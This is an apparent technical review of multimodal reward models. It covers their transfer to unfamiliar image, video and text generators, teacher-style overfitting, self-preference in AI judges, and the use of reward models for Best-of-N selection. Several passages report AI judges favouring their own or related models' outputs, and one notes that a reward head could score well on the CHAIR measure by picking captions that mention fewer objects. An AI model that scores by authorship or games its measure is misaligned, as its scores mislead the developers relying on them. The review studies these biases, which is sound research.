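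The second stage adds unlabelled images from four generators, ranging from the old Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Qwen-Image. It also adds a component that estimates how capable a generator is from its images, and the reward model uses this estimate to adjust its scores. Training also includes a loss for ranking images from different generators against one another. Some of the ten-point rise on familiar data could therefore come from recognising the stronger generator. That can't explain the rise on Qwen-Image, where both images come from the same generator.

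Qwen-Image was part of both training stages, so HPSv3++'s final scores do not measure transfer to an unseen generator. They show that a developer can repair a reward model for a particular generator after collecting about 200,000 new human-labelled pairs. HPSv3++ scored slightly below HPSv3 on two older benchmarks (66.0% against 66.8% on ImageReward, and 70.5% against 72.2% on PickScore), so the adaptation may have slightly reduced performance on them.

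### When training changes the generator

A familiar generator can also become unfamiliar during reinforcement learning, because the reward model's scores change the policy, whose new outputs may look different from anything in the reward model's training data. *HPSv3++* measures this by the spread of scores among images made from the same prompt. As training went on, the images became more alike, and the standard deviation of HPSv3's scores fell from 1.07 to 0.82. With HPSv3++, the standard deviation rose from 1.23 to 2.67.

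The wider spread of HPSv3++'s scores is weak evidence that it distinguishes the images better. Doubling every score doubles the spread without changing the ranking, and GRPO normally divides rewards by their standard deviation, so such scaling doesn't affect its training signal. HPSv3++ also receives the stage of training as an input, and one of its losses encourages a wider spread. Increasing only that input, with the images fixed, widened the spread in 98.3% of the groups.

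A direct test would have people label pairs from several points in the policy's training and measure the reward model's accuracy at each one. The researchers ran a smaller human test at the end, in which 12 people compared images from two versions of Qwen-Image on 100 prompts. They preferred the version trained with HPSv3++ to the one trained with HPSv3 in 77.5% of comparisons. The new reward model therefore probably gives a better training signal, but the test doesn't show that its wider spread is the reason.

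### Unfamiliar generators of video with sound

*VA-Judger*, from August 2026, comes closer to a clean test of new generators. Its training clips come from the open models LTX-2, Ovi and daVinci-MagiHuman. Its test set has 500 human-labelled pairs from five models that contributed no training clips: Kling 2.6, Wan 2.6, Sora 2 and two versions of Veo 3.1.

| Judge | Familiar generators, easy pairs (400) | Familiar generators, hard pairs (250) | Unfamiliar generators (500) |
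|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni, untrained backbone | 63.3% | 54.8% | 55.0% |
| VA-Judger | 76.3% | 66.0% | 63.4% |
| VideoAlign, an automatic measure of video quality | 62.3% | 53.2% | 48.4% |
| Audiobox Aesthetics, an automatic measure of audio quality | 58.5% | 50.0% | 44.0% |
| CLAP, an automatic measure of match between text and sound | 51.3% | 52.0% | 66.2% |

VA-Judger scored 2.6 points lower on unfamiliar generators than on the hard familiar pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about seven points, so the results are consistent with anything from a drop of ten points to a rise of nearly five. On unfamiliar generators, VA-Judger beat the backbone by 8.4 points, with a margin of error of about six, so at least some of what it learned seems to transfer.

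The two sets of pairs also differ in their prompt sources and in how the clips were paired. Each hard familiar pair contains two clips from one model, generated with different random seeds, while each unfamiliar pair contains clips from two different commercial models. If larger differences in quality make the unfamiliar pairs easier, they could hide part of the drop. The backbone scored about the same on both sets, but its scores were too close to chance to show much about their difficulty.

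Surprisingly, CLAP scores close to chance on familiar generators but higher than VA-Judger on unfamiliar ones, though its lead over VA-Judger is within the margin of error. Perhaps the commercial models differ mostly in whether they produce the requested sounds, but it is hard to tell without results for each generator.

The team did not adapt VA-Judger to the new generators. Most of its training pairs compare two clips from the same model, which protects it against learning to judge clips by recognising their generator. Such pairs are hard to label automatically. In pilot tests on 200 easy pairs and 200 hard ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 80% of the easy pairs but only 60% of the hard ones, so the team had people label all 9,146 hard pairs and name the aspects of quality that decided each choice.

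Gemini still wrote the reasons used in supervised fine-tuning. The team kept 4,436 hard-pair judgments in which Gemini chose the same winner as the annotators and scored it higher on every aspect the annotators had named. In the reinforcement learning that followed, half of the reward was for choosing the right winner and half for ranking the clips correctly on those aspects.

Calling these models "unfamiliar" is again slightly generous, because Google makes both Veo and Gemini, and Alibaba makes both Wan and the backbone. Only Kling and Sora come from developers with no other part in VA-Judger's training.

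### How to test a held-out family

A sound test starts by listing every role each family played. The obvious roles are generator, teacher and backbone, but a family can also write captions, filter pairs or label the test data. The list should classify models by ancestry as well as name, so that Molmo-7B counts partly as Qwen.

The researchers then remove one family from all these roles, retrain the reward model, and compare it with the original on answers from that family:

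transfer loss = accuracy when trained with the family − accuracy when trained without it.

Both reward models judge the same pairs, so a difference in their accuracy can't come from the difficulty of the pairs, as it could in the studies of Qwen-Image and VA-Judger. The researchers should replace the removed training pairs with pairs from other families, because a smaller training set could itself lower accuracy. Repeating the comparison for several families would show whether the result for one is typical.

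Omni-RRM's data allows only a partial test on unseen model families. Researchers could hold out LLaVA by replacing its pairs and retraining. Holding out Qwen would require a new dataset and a different backbone, because every pairing of generators included a Qwen model and the backbone is also Qwen.

Testing a reward model on unseen model families requires two kinds of response pairs. Pairs written by a single held-out model show whether the reward model can judge quality when authorship offers no clue. Pairs with one response from a held-out model and one from a familiar model can reveal bias towards the familiar one. For example, a reward model that scores Qwen's style highly might judge two Claude responses well, yet still prefer Qwen's response when Claude's is better. People should label both kinds of pairs, because labels from the teacher model would let its family influence the test.

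Each family also needs enough pairs. The 95% margin of error for an accuracy p measured on n pairs is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

At 70% accuracy, the margin of error is nine points for 100 pairs and four points for 500. With separate sets of pairs for familiar and unfamiliar model families, detecting a drop from 70% to 65% four times out of five would require about 1,400 pairs in each set. Comparing two reward models on the same pairs usually requires fewer pairs. If several pairs share a prompt, they are not fully independent, so the margin should be wider.

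An easier first step for Omni-RRM would be to break down its existing Multimodal RewardBench score by the model that wrote each answer. Each of the six models should appear in about 218 of the 654 preference pairs, which gives a margin of error of about six points per model. That would be enough to detect a family on which the 15-point gain over the backbone had disappeared.

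## Testing whether the model has learned the teachers' style

A teacher model's labels are meant to mark the better answer, but they also reflect the teacher's stylistic biases, such as favoring bulleted lists or a certain way of opening a reply. Teacher-style overfitting occurs when a reward model learns those biases instead of answer quality. Kong and colleagues infer "limited teacher-style overfitting" in Omni-RRM from its results on benchmarks and on model families they call unseen, but they did not test for it directly.

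Omni-RRM trained on text from its teachers, GPT-4o-mini and Doubao, so its judgments should sound like theirs. That is a problem only if it also prefers answers that sound like its teachers when those answers are no better.

### How a taste can reach the student

The reward model can learn the teachers' style most directly from their labels. Omni-RRM guards against this mainly by keeping only the pairs on which two teachers agree, but this removes one teacher's taste only if the other has the opposite taste. Suppose two answers are equally good and one uses a bulleted list, and that GPT-4o-mini picks the list 70% of the time while Doubao picks each answer half the time. If their choices are otherwise independent, they agree on the list in 35% of such pairs and on the other answer in 15%, so the list wins 70% of the pairs that are kept, the same rate as with GPT-4o-mini alone.

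Keeping only the pairs on which both teachers agree strengthens a preference they share. If each teacher independently picks the list 60% of the time, the list wins 36 / (36 + 16) = 69% of the remaining pairs. Omni-RRM's pipeline also discards pairs that either teacher calls equal, which helps as long as the teachers recognize when answers are equal.

A reward model can also learn its teachers' style from their written reasons. Omni-RRM merges the teachers' reasons and uses a fixed format, which limits how closely it writes like any one teacher but doesn't directly affect which answers it prefers.

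A model's writing and its preferences could be linked, though. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, cite earlier findings that language models acting as judges give higher scores to text to which they assign high probability. Fine-tuning on a teacher's reasons raises the probability the student assigns to the teacher's phrasing, so the student might also score answers with that phrasing higher. This is plausible but untested in multimodal reward models.

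Finally, if a teacher favours its own model family and that family also generated some of the candidate answers, the student will learn from the labels to prefer that family's style. Omni-RRM avoids this because neither OpenAI nor ByteDance made any of its generators. It could still learn to prefer Qwen's style, since a Qwen model nearly always beat LLaVA in its image data.

Other datasets have had the same weakness. *DT2IT-MRM* reports a text-style bias in the data for IXC-2.5-Reward, another multimodal reward model, and attributes it to the use of a single model to generate all the rejected answers.

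### Why a good benchmark score doesn't settle it

Bias toward the style of the teacher's model family can raise a reward model's benchmark score. Suppose every pair in a benchmark has one answer from that family, and that answer is the better one in 65% of pairs. An unbiased reward model is right 70% of the time whichever answer is better. A biased one is right 85% of the time when the family's answer is better and 50% of the time when it is worse. The biased model's overall score is 0.65 × 85% + 0.35 × 50%, or about 73%, which is about three points above the unbiased model's.

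Learning the teachers' style is a real concern for Omni-RRM because OpenAI models wrote or rated some of the answers in three of its four main tests. A preference learned from GPT-4o-mini could have helped or hurt on these tests, and the total score can't show which. An easy first check would be to report accuracy separately for pairs the OpenAI answer won and pairs it lost.

### Self-preference in multimodal judges

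A reward model can overfit to its teachers' style only if the teachers have preferences of their own. Koyama and colleagues tested 12 multimodal models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Each model wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 images. Each then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human reference captions for comparison and once without, for a total of 1,296,000 scores.

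A model might score its own captions highly because they are good, and some judges are more generous than others. With references, DeepSeek-VL2 gave an average score of 0.82 out of 1, and Molmo gave 0.49. Koyama and colleagues correct for both problems by standardising the average scores twice, each time subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation.

The table shows the method on three invented models. Each cell gives the average raw score, that score standardised within the judge's column, and the result standardised again within the writer's row.

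| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions by A | 90 → 1.2 → 1.4 | 50 → 0 → −0.7 | 60 → 0 → −0.7 |
| Captions by B | 80 → 0 → 0 | 60 → 1.2 → 1.2 | 50 → −1.2 → −1.2 |
| Captions by C | 70 → −1.2 → −0.7 | 40 → −1.2 → −0.7 | 70 → 1.2 → 1.4 |

Judge A's scores have a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 8.2, so its 90 becomes (90 − 80) / 8.2 = 1.2. This step corrects for A's tendency to give high scores. A's captions now have values of 1.2, 0 and 0 from the three judges. The row step subtracts their mean of 0.4, which represents the captions' quality, and divides by their standard deviation of 0.6. A's score for its own captions is then about 1.4. A positive number on the diagonal means a judge rates its own captions more favourably than the other judges do.

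All 12 models had positive self-scores, both with and without references. Without references, the scores ranged from 0.86 for Molmo to 3.03 for InternVL2.5-8B, with GPT-4o at 1.08 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1.84. Adding references did not reliably lower the scores, as GPT-4o's fell to 0.55 but Gemini's rose to 2.64.

These numbers are good evidence that self-preference exists but poor evidence of its size. In the example, A's captions would have had the same final values if the column step had given 0.01, 0 and 0. With 12 judges, no value can exceed √11, about 3.3, so InternVL's 3.03 means that it was nearly alone in rating its own captions so favorably, though the gap in raw points could still be small.

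One extreme judge can also distort a row. LLaVA-1.5 scored Qwen2.5-VL's captions so low (−3.25) that the score inflated the row's standard deviation and shrank every other value. Qwen2.5-VL's score for its own captions was 0.49 with LLaVA-1.5 on the panel and 0.93 without it.

The method also uses the panel's average judgment to measure quality. If all 12 models favor something that people don't, the row step subtracts that shared preference along with real quality, so the method can't detect it.

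Self-preference can also come from misreading the image. A model that misreads an image when writing a caption will often misread it the same way when judging. Gemini described some wood in one image as beehives, added a beekeeper who wasn't there, and gave the caption a perfect score. DeepSeek-VL2 mistook a bow for a blowgun and scored that caption well above its own average. Inheriting such errors is as bad for a reward model as inheriting a preference for the teacher's style, but the remedy is different, because rewriting a caption in another style would not correct them.

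Some related models also favoured each other's captions. Four of the models are built on Qwen language models, and 9 of the 12 scores they gave one another's captions were positive. Only one of the 495 possible groups of four had a higher count. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two later LLaVA models, which reuse parts of its training data or components. Koyama and colleagues also found a strong mutual preference between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different developers, so choosing teachers from two companies doesn't guarantee different preferences.

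### Comparing judges with an outside standard

Measuring self-preference against better judgments avoids some of these problems. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for text by taking how often a judge prefers its own answers and subtracting how often three strong models prefer them. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answers over those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time, while the three strong models picked Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time. Qwen therefore underrated its own answers, if anything, although the 52.3% alone would suggest a slight bias towards them.

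Chen and colleagues found much more self-preference in small models. Qwen2.5-0.5B chose its own answers 41.7 percentage points more often than strong models chose them, compared with 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version. Part of this difference may just be poor judgment. A model that guesses picks its own answers half the time, so if the strong models prefer them only 8% of the time, it shows an excess of 42 points without any bias.

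*PRIMEAPE* (2026) deals with this better by using human labels and a set of control judges. If a judge picks its own family's answers 8 points more often than people do, and six unrelated judges pick those answers 3 points more often than people do, the judge's self-preference is 5 points. Most pairs of judge and generator showed positive self-preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) applies a related idea to medical answers, comparing the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank outside judges give it.

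### From a teacher to a student

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun et al., 2025) measured how a model's preferences pass to student models trained on its text. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B and of Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. The three original models then judged the students against each other.

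The leakage score for a pair of students is the average of their two excesses. A student's excess is the percentage by which its win rate from its own teacher exceeds the average of its win rates from both teachers. For example, if GPT-4o gives its student a 62% win rate and Gemini gives that student 38%, the average is 50% and the student's excess is 12 / 50 = 24%.

With Mistral as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, but −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was the same with Qwen, so every large effect involved Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may have similar tastes, which this score can't detect because it only compares two judges with each other. The score is also positive if just one of the two judges is biased.

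The strength of the effect depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data.

| Relation of the judge to the data's author | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The author had trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series (such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) | 2.8% |

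The second row is striking because the taste was almost as strong after an extra generation of training, even when the prompts were different. One Mistral model learned from the judge's answers and wrote new answers, and a second Mistral model learned from those.

The leakage score depended heavily on the type of training. It was 23.6% when the students were fine-tuned on the teachers' answers, but 5.2% when the teachers only chose between existing answers and the students learned from those choices with direct preference optimization (which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model). This suggests that written text carries more of a teacher's taste than labels do. However, this is only one comparison, and it may not apply to Omni-RRM. The students were policies that learned to write answers, while Omni-RRM learned to write judgments and was trained on both the teachers'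 text and their labels.

Reading a model's answers is an unreliable way to tell whether it has learned its teachers' style. The judges could not recognise their own students' answers much better than chance, yet a small text classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that students acquired a hidden preference the researchers had given their teacher, along with some of the teacher's habits of wording, after being fine-tuned on data it had produced for an unrelated task involving images and numbers.

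### Style in finished reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for a taste for particular models' styles in five text reward models. They first needed a number for how much an answer resembles the writing of a given language model m:

resemblance to m = (log probability per byte under m) − (median log probability per byte under nine other models).

Subtracting the median matters because a fluent, ordinary sentence is probable under every model. Fein and colleagues calculated the difference for ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on 4,800 answers, and correlated it with each answer's reward.

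The average correlation, ignoring its sign, was between 0.08 and 0.12 for all five reward models. Squaring these correlations shows that roughly 1% of the variance in reward ranks is associated with style. Fein and colleagues report 4% to 16% for individual language models. The largest correlation in their results is 0.37, or 14%, between a reward model built on Qwen3-0.6B and the style of Qwen2.5-7B.

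These correlations do not control for quality. If answers that resemble Qwen2.5-7B's tend to be better, even a perfect reward model would show a positive correlation. The results hint at this. All five reward models favour Qwen2.5-7B's style, including one from 2023, which can't have learned this preference from Qwen2.5's answers because Qwen2.5 did not exist then.

The backbone seems to have little effect on which model's style a reward model favors. Two of the reward models share a training procedure, but one is built on Llama-3.1-8B and the other on Qwen3-8B. Their correlations with Llama-3.1-8B's style are 0.19 and 0.17, and with Qwen3-8B's style 0.08 and 0.06, so neither particularly favors the style of its own backbone.

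Fein and colleagues class style as a bias that resists simple removal. The simple method finds a direction p in the reward model's internal state h that separates two groups of answers, then subtracts it:

h_new = h − (p · h) p.

This worked well for biases such as answer length. For style, their data is less discouraging than their conclusion. They measured how well a linear classifier could separate the two groups before and after removing one direction, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In four of the five reward models, the score fell from 0.66–0.85 to about 0.54, close to chance. In the fifth, it stayed clearly above chance, at 0.62. The missing test is whether this removal also reduces the correlation between style and reward, and whether it preserves accuracy.

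*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolates style more cleanly by editing one feature of an answer at a time and comparing the choices of people and reward models. The features had an average correlation of 0.36 with the trained models' preferences and −0.12 with people's, so the models tended to score answers higher for features that people slightly disliked.

### A teacher-swap experiment

There is some evidence for each step, but no published study seems to trace a teacher's tastes from the teacher to a multimodal reward model. Koyama and colleagues studied judges with no reward training, Li, Sun and colleagues studied text policies, and Fein and colleagues did not trace the tastes they found to a teacher. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* comes close, but its student is not a reward model.

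*RubricRM* (2026) includes part of the necessary experiment. It took 400 pairs of images with human labels and had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna each write a rubric explaining the human choice. Two teachers' rubrics shared at least one criterion for 91.5% of the pairs, but the average overlap was only 0.534. The teachers evidently emphasise different things even when the label is fixed. *RubricRM* did not train a reward model on each teacher's rubrics to see whether the students differ.

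A full experiment would train pairs of reward models that differ in just one respect.

| Route tested | What differs between the two models | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Teacher A or teacher B chooses the better answer | Answer pairs, with no written reasons |
| Written reasons | Teacher A or teacher B writes the reasons | Answer pairs and human labels |
| Generators | Some answers come from A's family or from an unrelated one | Prompts, with A as the teacher |

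The backbone and training settings should be the same throughout. Reward models can inherit biases from pretraining (*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, 2026), and with a shared backbone these biases affect both models and largely cancel out. In the labels test, the two training sets should also contain the same pairs. If each teacher could discard the pairs it found difficult, the sets would differ in more than their labels.

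The test pairs need one answer in the style of A's family and one in the style of B's, with no difference in quality. Researchers could write down a set of verified facts about an image, have a model from each family turn them into an answer, and keep the pairs on which a panel of people splits about evenly. For the labels and the written reasons, the result is then

style effect = share of A-style answers chosen by the A-trained model − share chosen by the B-trained model.

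If the two shares are 56% and 47%, the effect is 9 percentage points. Any small quality difference that the panel missed should affect both models about equally. A second set of test pairs, in which people do have a preference and each family wins half the time, would show how much favoring the teachers' style reduces accuracy.

About 1,000 test pairs should be enough to detect an effect of 5 points. If the two reward models disagree on 30% of the pairs, the margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.3 / 1000), or 3.4 points. Each model should also be trained several times, because two runs on identical data can differ by a few points.

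Kong and colleagues could run a partial version of this test without paying for new labels. Their teachers chose the same winner in every pair that remained after filtering, so training one model on GPT-4o-mini's original scores and reasons and another on Doubao's would test what a model learns from the written judgments. Testing the effect of the labels would require restoring the pairs on which the teachers disagreed.

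### What reduces the problem

Making the two answers in a pair similar in style has the most direct support. When Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style, Llama-3.1-8B's excess preference for its own answers fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. Li, Sun and colleagues used a small Qwen model to neutralise the style of students' answers, and the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT-4o and Gemini, and from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini.

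Rewriting can fail, however. In a separate test against human labels, Li, Sun and colleagues measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured answers from its own students than answers from other models. Paraphrasing the answers did not reduce this gap, which went from 17.8 points to 18.7. Rewriting may also introduce the rewriter's style. Taking both answers from one generator, as in RLAIF-V, avoids that and leaves fewer stylistic differences for a teacher to favour, though the answers can still differ in length and layout.

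Another option is to add counterexamples to the training data, as *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* does with pairs in which the rejected answer has the unwanted feature. This requires knowing which features to target, so it works better for a bias towards lists than for a model family's style that a classifier can detect but nobody can describe.

The evidence for mixing teachers is mostly indirect. Li, Sun and colleagues replaced part of one model's training data with human writing or with answers from many models, and leakage fell roughly in line with that model's share. But there was no safe threshold, and even a small share had an effect. Mixing two teachers with similar preferences also wouldn't dilute the preferences they share. Wang, Wei and colleagues used one teacher for RationalRewards. They suggest using several as a future improvement, and say they have not done a comprehensive bias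 audit.

Koyama and colleagues combined several judges of image captions into an ensemble, Pomms, which weights their scores to match human ratings. The table shows the results as they added judges. Agreement with people is a rank correlation multiplied by 100.

| Judge | Self-preference score | Agreement with people, Nebula | Agreement with people, Flickr8k-Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 1.08 | 56.1 | 61.5 |
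| GPT-4o and InternVL2.5-8B | 1.31 | 56.4 | 61.5 |
| The above and Eagle2-9B | 0.45 | 56.6 | 62.7 |
| The above and LLaVA-OneVision-7B | −0.19 | 56.6 | 60.6 |
| The above and DeepSeek-VL2 | 0.15 | 56.4 | 59.0 |

Two judges did no better than GPT-4o alone, so a pipeline with two teachers may gain nothing from the second. Three judges cut the score by more than half and agreed with people slightly more. Koyama and colleagues highlight the five-member version, but the three-member one seems better because it is cheaper and matches people more closely on both datasets. The five-member version also retains some preferences despite its low score, including −0.90 for captions by LLaVA-OneVision and 0.67 for those by Qwen2.5-VL. Nobody seems to have trained a reward model on the ensemble's labels to see whether the benefit carries over.

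A small set of human labels may be the cheapest way to reduce this bias. In the test where paraphrasing failed, Li, Sun and colleagues also used a held-out set to estimate GPT-4's bias and adjust its verdicts. This reduced the bias from 17.8 points to 7.3. When they changed the prompt instead, the bias was 18.3 points.

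## Using the reward model to select answers and train other models

A reward model's benchmark score matters only if the model improves other models' answers. Kong and colleagues tested whether Omni-RRM does this using Best-of-N selection. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B wrote five answers to each question, and Omni-RRM compared them in pairs to choose one. The main baseline was a majority vote, which takes the most common of the five answers and needs no reward model.

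Omni-RRM beat the vote by 0.6 points on MMMU (college-level questions about images), 0.9 on Video-MME and 1.7 on AVQA. On MMMU's 900 validation questions, 0.6 points would be about five questions. Kong and colleagues count AVQA as audio, but its questions are about video with sound, so part of that gain may come from the visuals. All three gains are small next to Omni-RRM's 10.8-point gain on preference benchmarks. They were bound to be somewhat smaller, because selection can help only when the five answers differ and at least one is right.

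UnifiedReward-Think did better than Omni-RRM on MMMU in Kong and colleagues' table of running times, although they write that Omni-RRM gave the largest gains in every modality. Selecting answers with UnifiedReward-Think improved on a single answer by 1.2 points, compared with 1.0 for Omni-RRM, and each comparison took 2.3 seconds instead of 3.6. At 3.6 seconds each, Omni-RRM would need 36 seconds to compare all ten pairs of five answers once. Kong and colleagues also say that selection helped "across various models", but they varied only the judge and always used Omni-RRM's own backbone as the policy.

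### A linear head that learns from edited captions

Li, Fan and colleagues studied the link between benchmark scores and usefulness more closely. Their reward models are simple enough to retrain many times with one change at a time. They freeze a Qwen3-VL backbone and train only a linear head, which scores an answer as

score(x, q, y) = w · (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n.

Here x is the image, q the prompt and y an answer of n tokens. Each h is the list of numbers the backbone computes for one token at a chosen layer, and w is a list of weights of the same length. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Training changes only w, which has 2,048 entries with the 2-billion-parameter backbone.

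In the earlier example, an edited caption describes the red fence beside two brown horses as blue. The backbone processes the photograph along with the caption, so its internal state should differ depending on whether the colour fits. Training adjusts the weights to turn this difference into a higher score for the true caption. The loss is Bradley–Terry, but it compares each original with all eight altered captions in its batch. In about two-thirds of the pairs, the altered caption changes individual words. In the rest, it shuffles the sentences, attaches the end of another caption, or is the caption of a different image.

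The best layer was 4 to 12 below the top, depending on the backbone. With the 4-billion-parameter backbone, it scored 5.8 points higher than the last layer. Li, Fan and colleagues used Multimodal RewardBench to choose the layer, so only their other benchmarks measure transfer. On VL-RewardBench, the head on the 32-billion-parameter backbone scored 72.4%, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o. But on MMRB2, the same backbone scored higher as an ordinary generative judge (64.6%) than with the head (59.9%).

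### Edited captions against AI labels

The team also trained on 15,000 of RLAIF-V's AI-labelled pairs and compared the results with those from training on 15,000 edited captions. The table shows results for the 2-billion-parameter backbone. The Multimodal RewardBench column excludes safety and visual question answering, and the VL-RewardBench column excludes 326 pairs that overlap with RLAIF-V.

| Training pairs | Backbone | New pairs of the same kind | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench |
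|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions with one word edited | Frozen | 82.0% | 57.4% | 74.7% |
| Captions with mixed edits | Frozen | 92% | 58.4% | — |
| RLAIF-V | Frozen | 55.1% | 54.4% | 67.2% |
| RLAIF-V | Trained | 63.7% | 61.3% | 72.7% |

With a frozen backbone, the reward model trained on edited captions scored 3 to 4 points higher on Multimodal RewardBench than the one trained on RLAIF-V. When the team trained the backbone too, the RLAIF-V model scored higher on that benchmark and nearly as high on VL-RewardBench. The AI labels evidently contain useful information that a linear head can't extract, since the frozen RLAIF-V head could barely predict the labels of new RLAIF-V pairs. The edited captions are also more than twice as long as the RLAIF-V responses, so the edited-caption model trained on more text from the same number of pairs.

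For a developer with the resources to train the whole model, this experiment shows that edited captions can substitute for AI labels, but not that they are better. Building 22,000 edited captions takes only ten seconds on one processor core.

Both captions in a training pair must have the same author. The head trained to prefer human captions to the policy's scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench. In all four captioning tests of Best-of-N selection, it also picked captions with more hallucinations than a random choice would have. A control head trained to prefer the policy's own captions to edited copies of them scored 68.9%. The policy's captions were therefore usable as training data, but pairing them with human captions taught the head to recognise a human author.

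### Equal scores, different preferences

Li, Fan and colleagues next trained two heads on different subsets of the edited captions. They split the captions using CLIP, an older model that measures how well a text matches an image. One subset had the edits that lowered CLIP's score most, and the other had edits that barely changed it.

The two heads were nearly tied on Multimodal RewardBench, at 59.7% and 60.3%. On VL-RewardBench's 749 hallucination questions, they scored 72.0% and 78.4%, a larger gap than sampling error would explain. The order reversed on its 317 reasoning questions (63.4% and 56.8%), but with so few questions, the reversal could be chance.

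It is less clear what the heads learned differently, because CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens and 43% of the edits came after that point. The split therefore separates early edits from late ones as well as obvious edits from subtle ones.

Answer length caused a much larger distortion. In the safety category of Multimodal RewardBench, the head on the 2-billion-parameter backbone scored 99.8% and the one on the 8-billion-parameter backbone scored 18.7%, after the same kind of training. The smaller model gave longer answers lower scores, while the larger one gave them higher scores, which would explain both results if the better answer in a safety pair is usually a short refusal. This category alone reverses the overall ranking. The smaller model leads 70.8% to 65.9% on the full benchmark but trails 60.2% to 65.8% on the five categories in the table above.

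### Choosing among sixteen answers

The team then used the heads to choose among 16 answers from each of two policies, Qwen3-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The table gives accuracy on 500 hard questions about photographs. The likelihood judge is an untrained model that picks the answer it assigns the highest probability.

| How the answer was chosen | Answers from the 2B policy | Answers from the 8B policy |
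|---|---|---|
| One answer, no selection | 68.4% | 64.8% |
| Majority vote | 73.6% | 66.8% |
| Likelihood judge | 71.4% | 76.0% |
| Head on the 2B backbone | 74.2% | 77.6% |
| Head on the 8B backbone | 76.2% | 74.0% |
| Perfect selection | 94.0% | 88.4% |

The larger head scores slightly higher on VL-RewardBench, but the smaller one chose better among the 8B policy's answers. The policy mattered more than either head's benchmark score. On these questions, the 8B policy tended to repeat its mistakes, so its majority answer was wrong 32% of the time and almost any outside judge could improve on majority voting. On MathVista and MMMU, where agreement is a good sign that an answer is correct, majority voting beat the heads by 1.4 to 3.8 points.

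Even in the favourable case, training may have added little. The smaller head's lead over the likelihood judge is within the margin of error.

Voting cannot be used for image captions, because every caption is different. On captions, the heads did no better than taking a single caption, although perfect selection would have removed most of the hallucinations. A further test, in which the team added altered copies of captions to the candidates, helps explain this result. Every scorer ranked the original above its copy at least 93% of the time. The heads had been trained to spot one false detail in otherwise identical captions. Choosing the most truthful of 16 independently written captions requires weighing different mistakes against each other, which they had not been trained to do.

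### Training on the policy's own mistakes

The obvious remedy is to train the reward model on the kind of comparisons it will have to make. Li, Fan and colleagues used automatic checks to pair right and wrong answers that the policies had given to the same prompt. They checked answers to questions against an answer key and checked captions with CHAIR, which flags mentions of objects that are not in the photograph. This produced 3,462 pairs, about 70% of them from questions.

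With a single caption per photograph, about 37% of captions mentioned an object that wasn't there. Using a head retrained on these pairs to choose among 16 captions lowered this by 5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.1).

The training pairs seem to come from the same pools of captions that the head then ranked. A second run is more convincing because it left out every training pair from one of the two captioning prompts and tested on that prompt. The rate still fell by 4.1 points. But the labels and the final measure both came from CHAIR. A head could do well by choosing captions that mention fewer objects, and the test would not show whether those captions left out something important.

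Meanwhile, accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell from 67.9% to 61.5%. It fell by about 8 points on the benchmark's hallucination questions, even though the head reduced hallucination in practice. The benchmark's pairs come from other models and contain other kinds of mistakes.

The retrained head's score on MMRB2's reasoning questions rose slightly, from 53.3% to 53.9%, so the abstract overstates the decline when it says that the head scores lower on every reward benchmark. With the 4-billion-parameter backbone, a head that started from the edited-caption weights and continued training on the policy's mistakes scored 69.0% on VL-RewardBench, up from 68.0%. Better selection therefore doesn't seem to require a worse benchmark score, though the team reports no captioning results for that head.

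The same method worked for generated images. Qwen-Image made 12 images for each of 160 difficult prompts, and an object detector checked whether they showed the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. An image chosen at random passed 76.5% of the time. Choosing with a head trained on 3,000 pairs labelled by this detector raised the pass rate by 5.4 points, while choosing with a head trained only on edited captions lowered it by 6.5 points.

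The team also trained the policy itself, Qwen3-VL-2B, with direct preference optimization on pairs of its own answers. The share of its captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 44.6% to 39.0% when a reward head chose the pairs. It fell to 41.2% when the pairs were random, so most of the improvement did not come from the reward model.

### Why VL-RewardBench can still predict Best-of-N results

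Li, Wei and colleagues measured the correlation above 0.9 against Best-of-N results on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU. Their finding is compatible with the results of Li, Fan and colleagues because the two teams tested different judges on different tasks.

A correlation depends on how much the judges differ. Suppose a judge's usefulness equals its benchmark accuracy plus an unrelated part with a standard deviation of 2 points. If accuracy itself has a standard deviation of s across the judges, the correlation is

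s / √(s² + 2²).

This gives 0.97 when judges range from poor to excellent (s = 8), but only 0.45 when heads differ by about a point (s = 1). A benchmark can therefore separate weak judges from strong ones but be of little help in choosing between two good ones.

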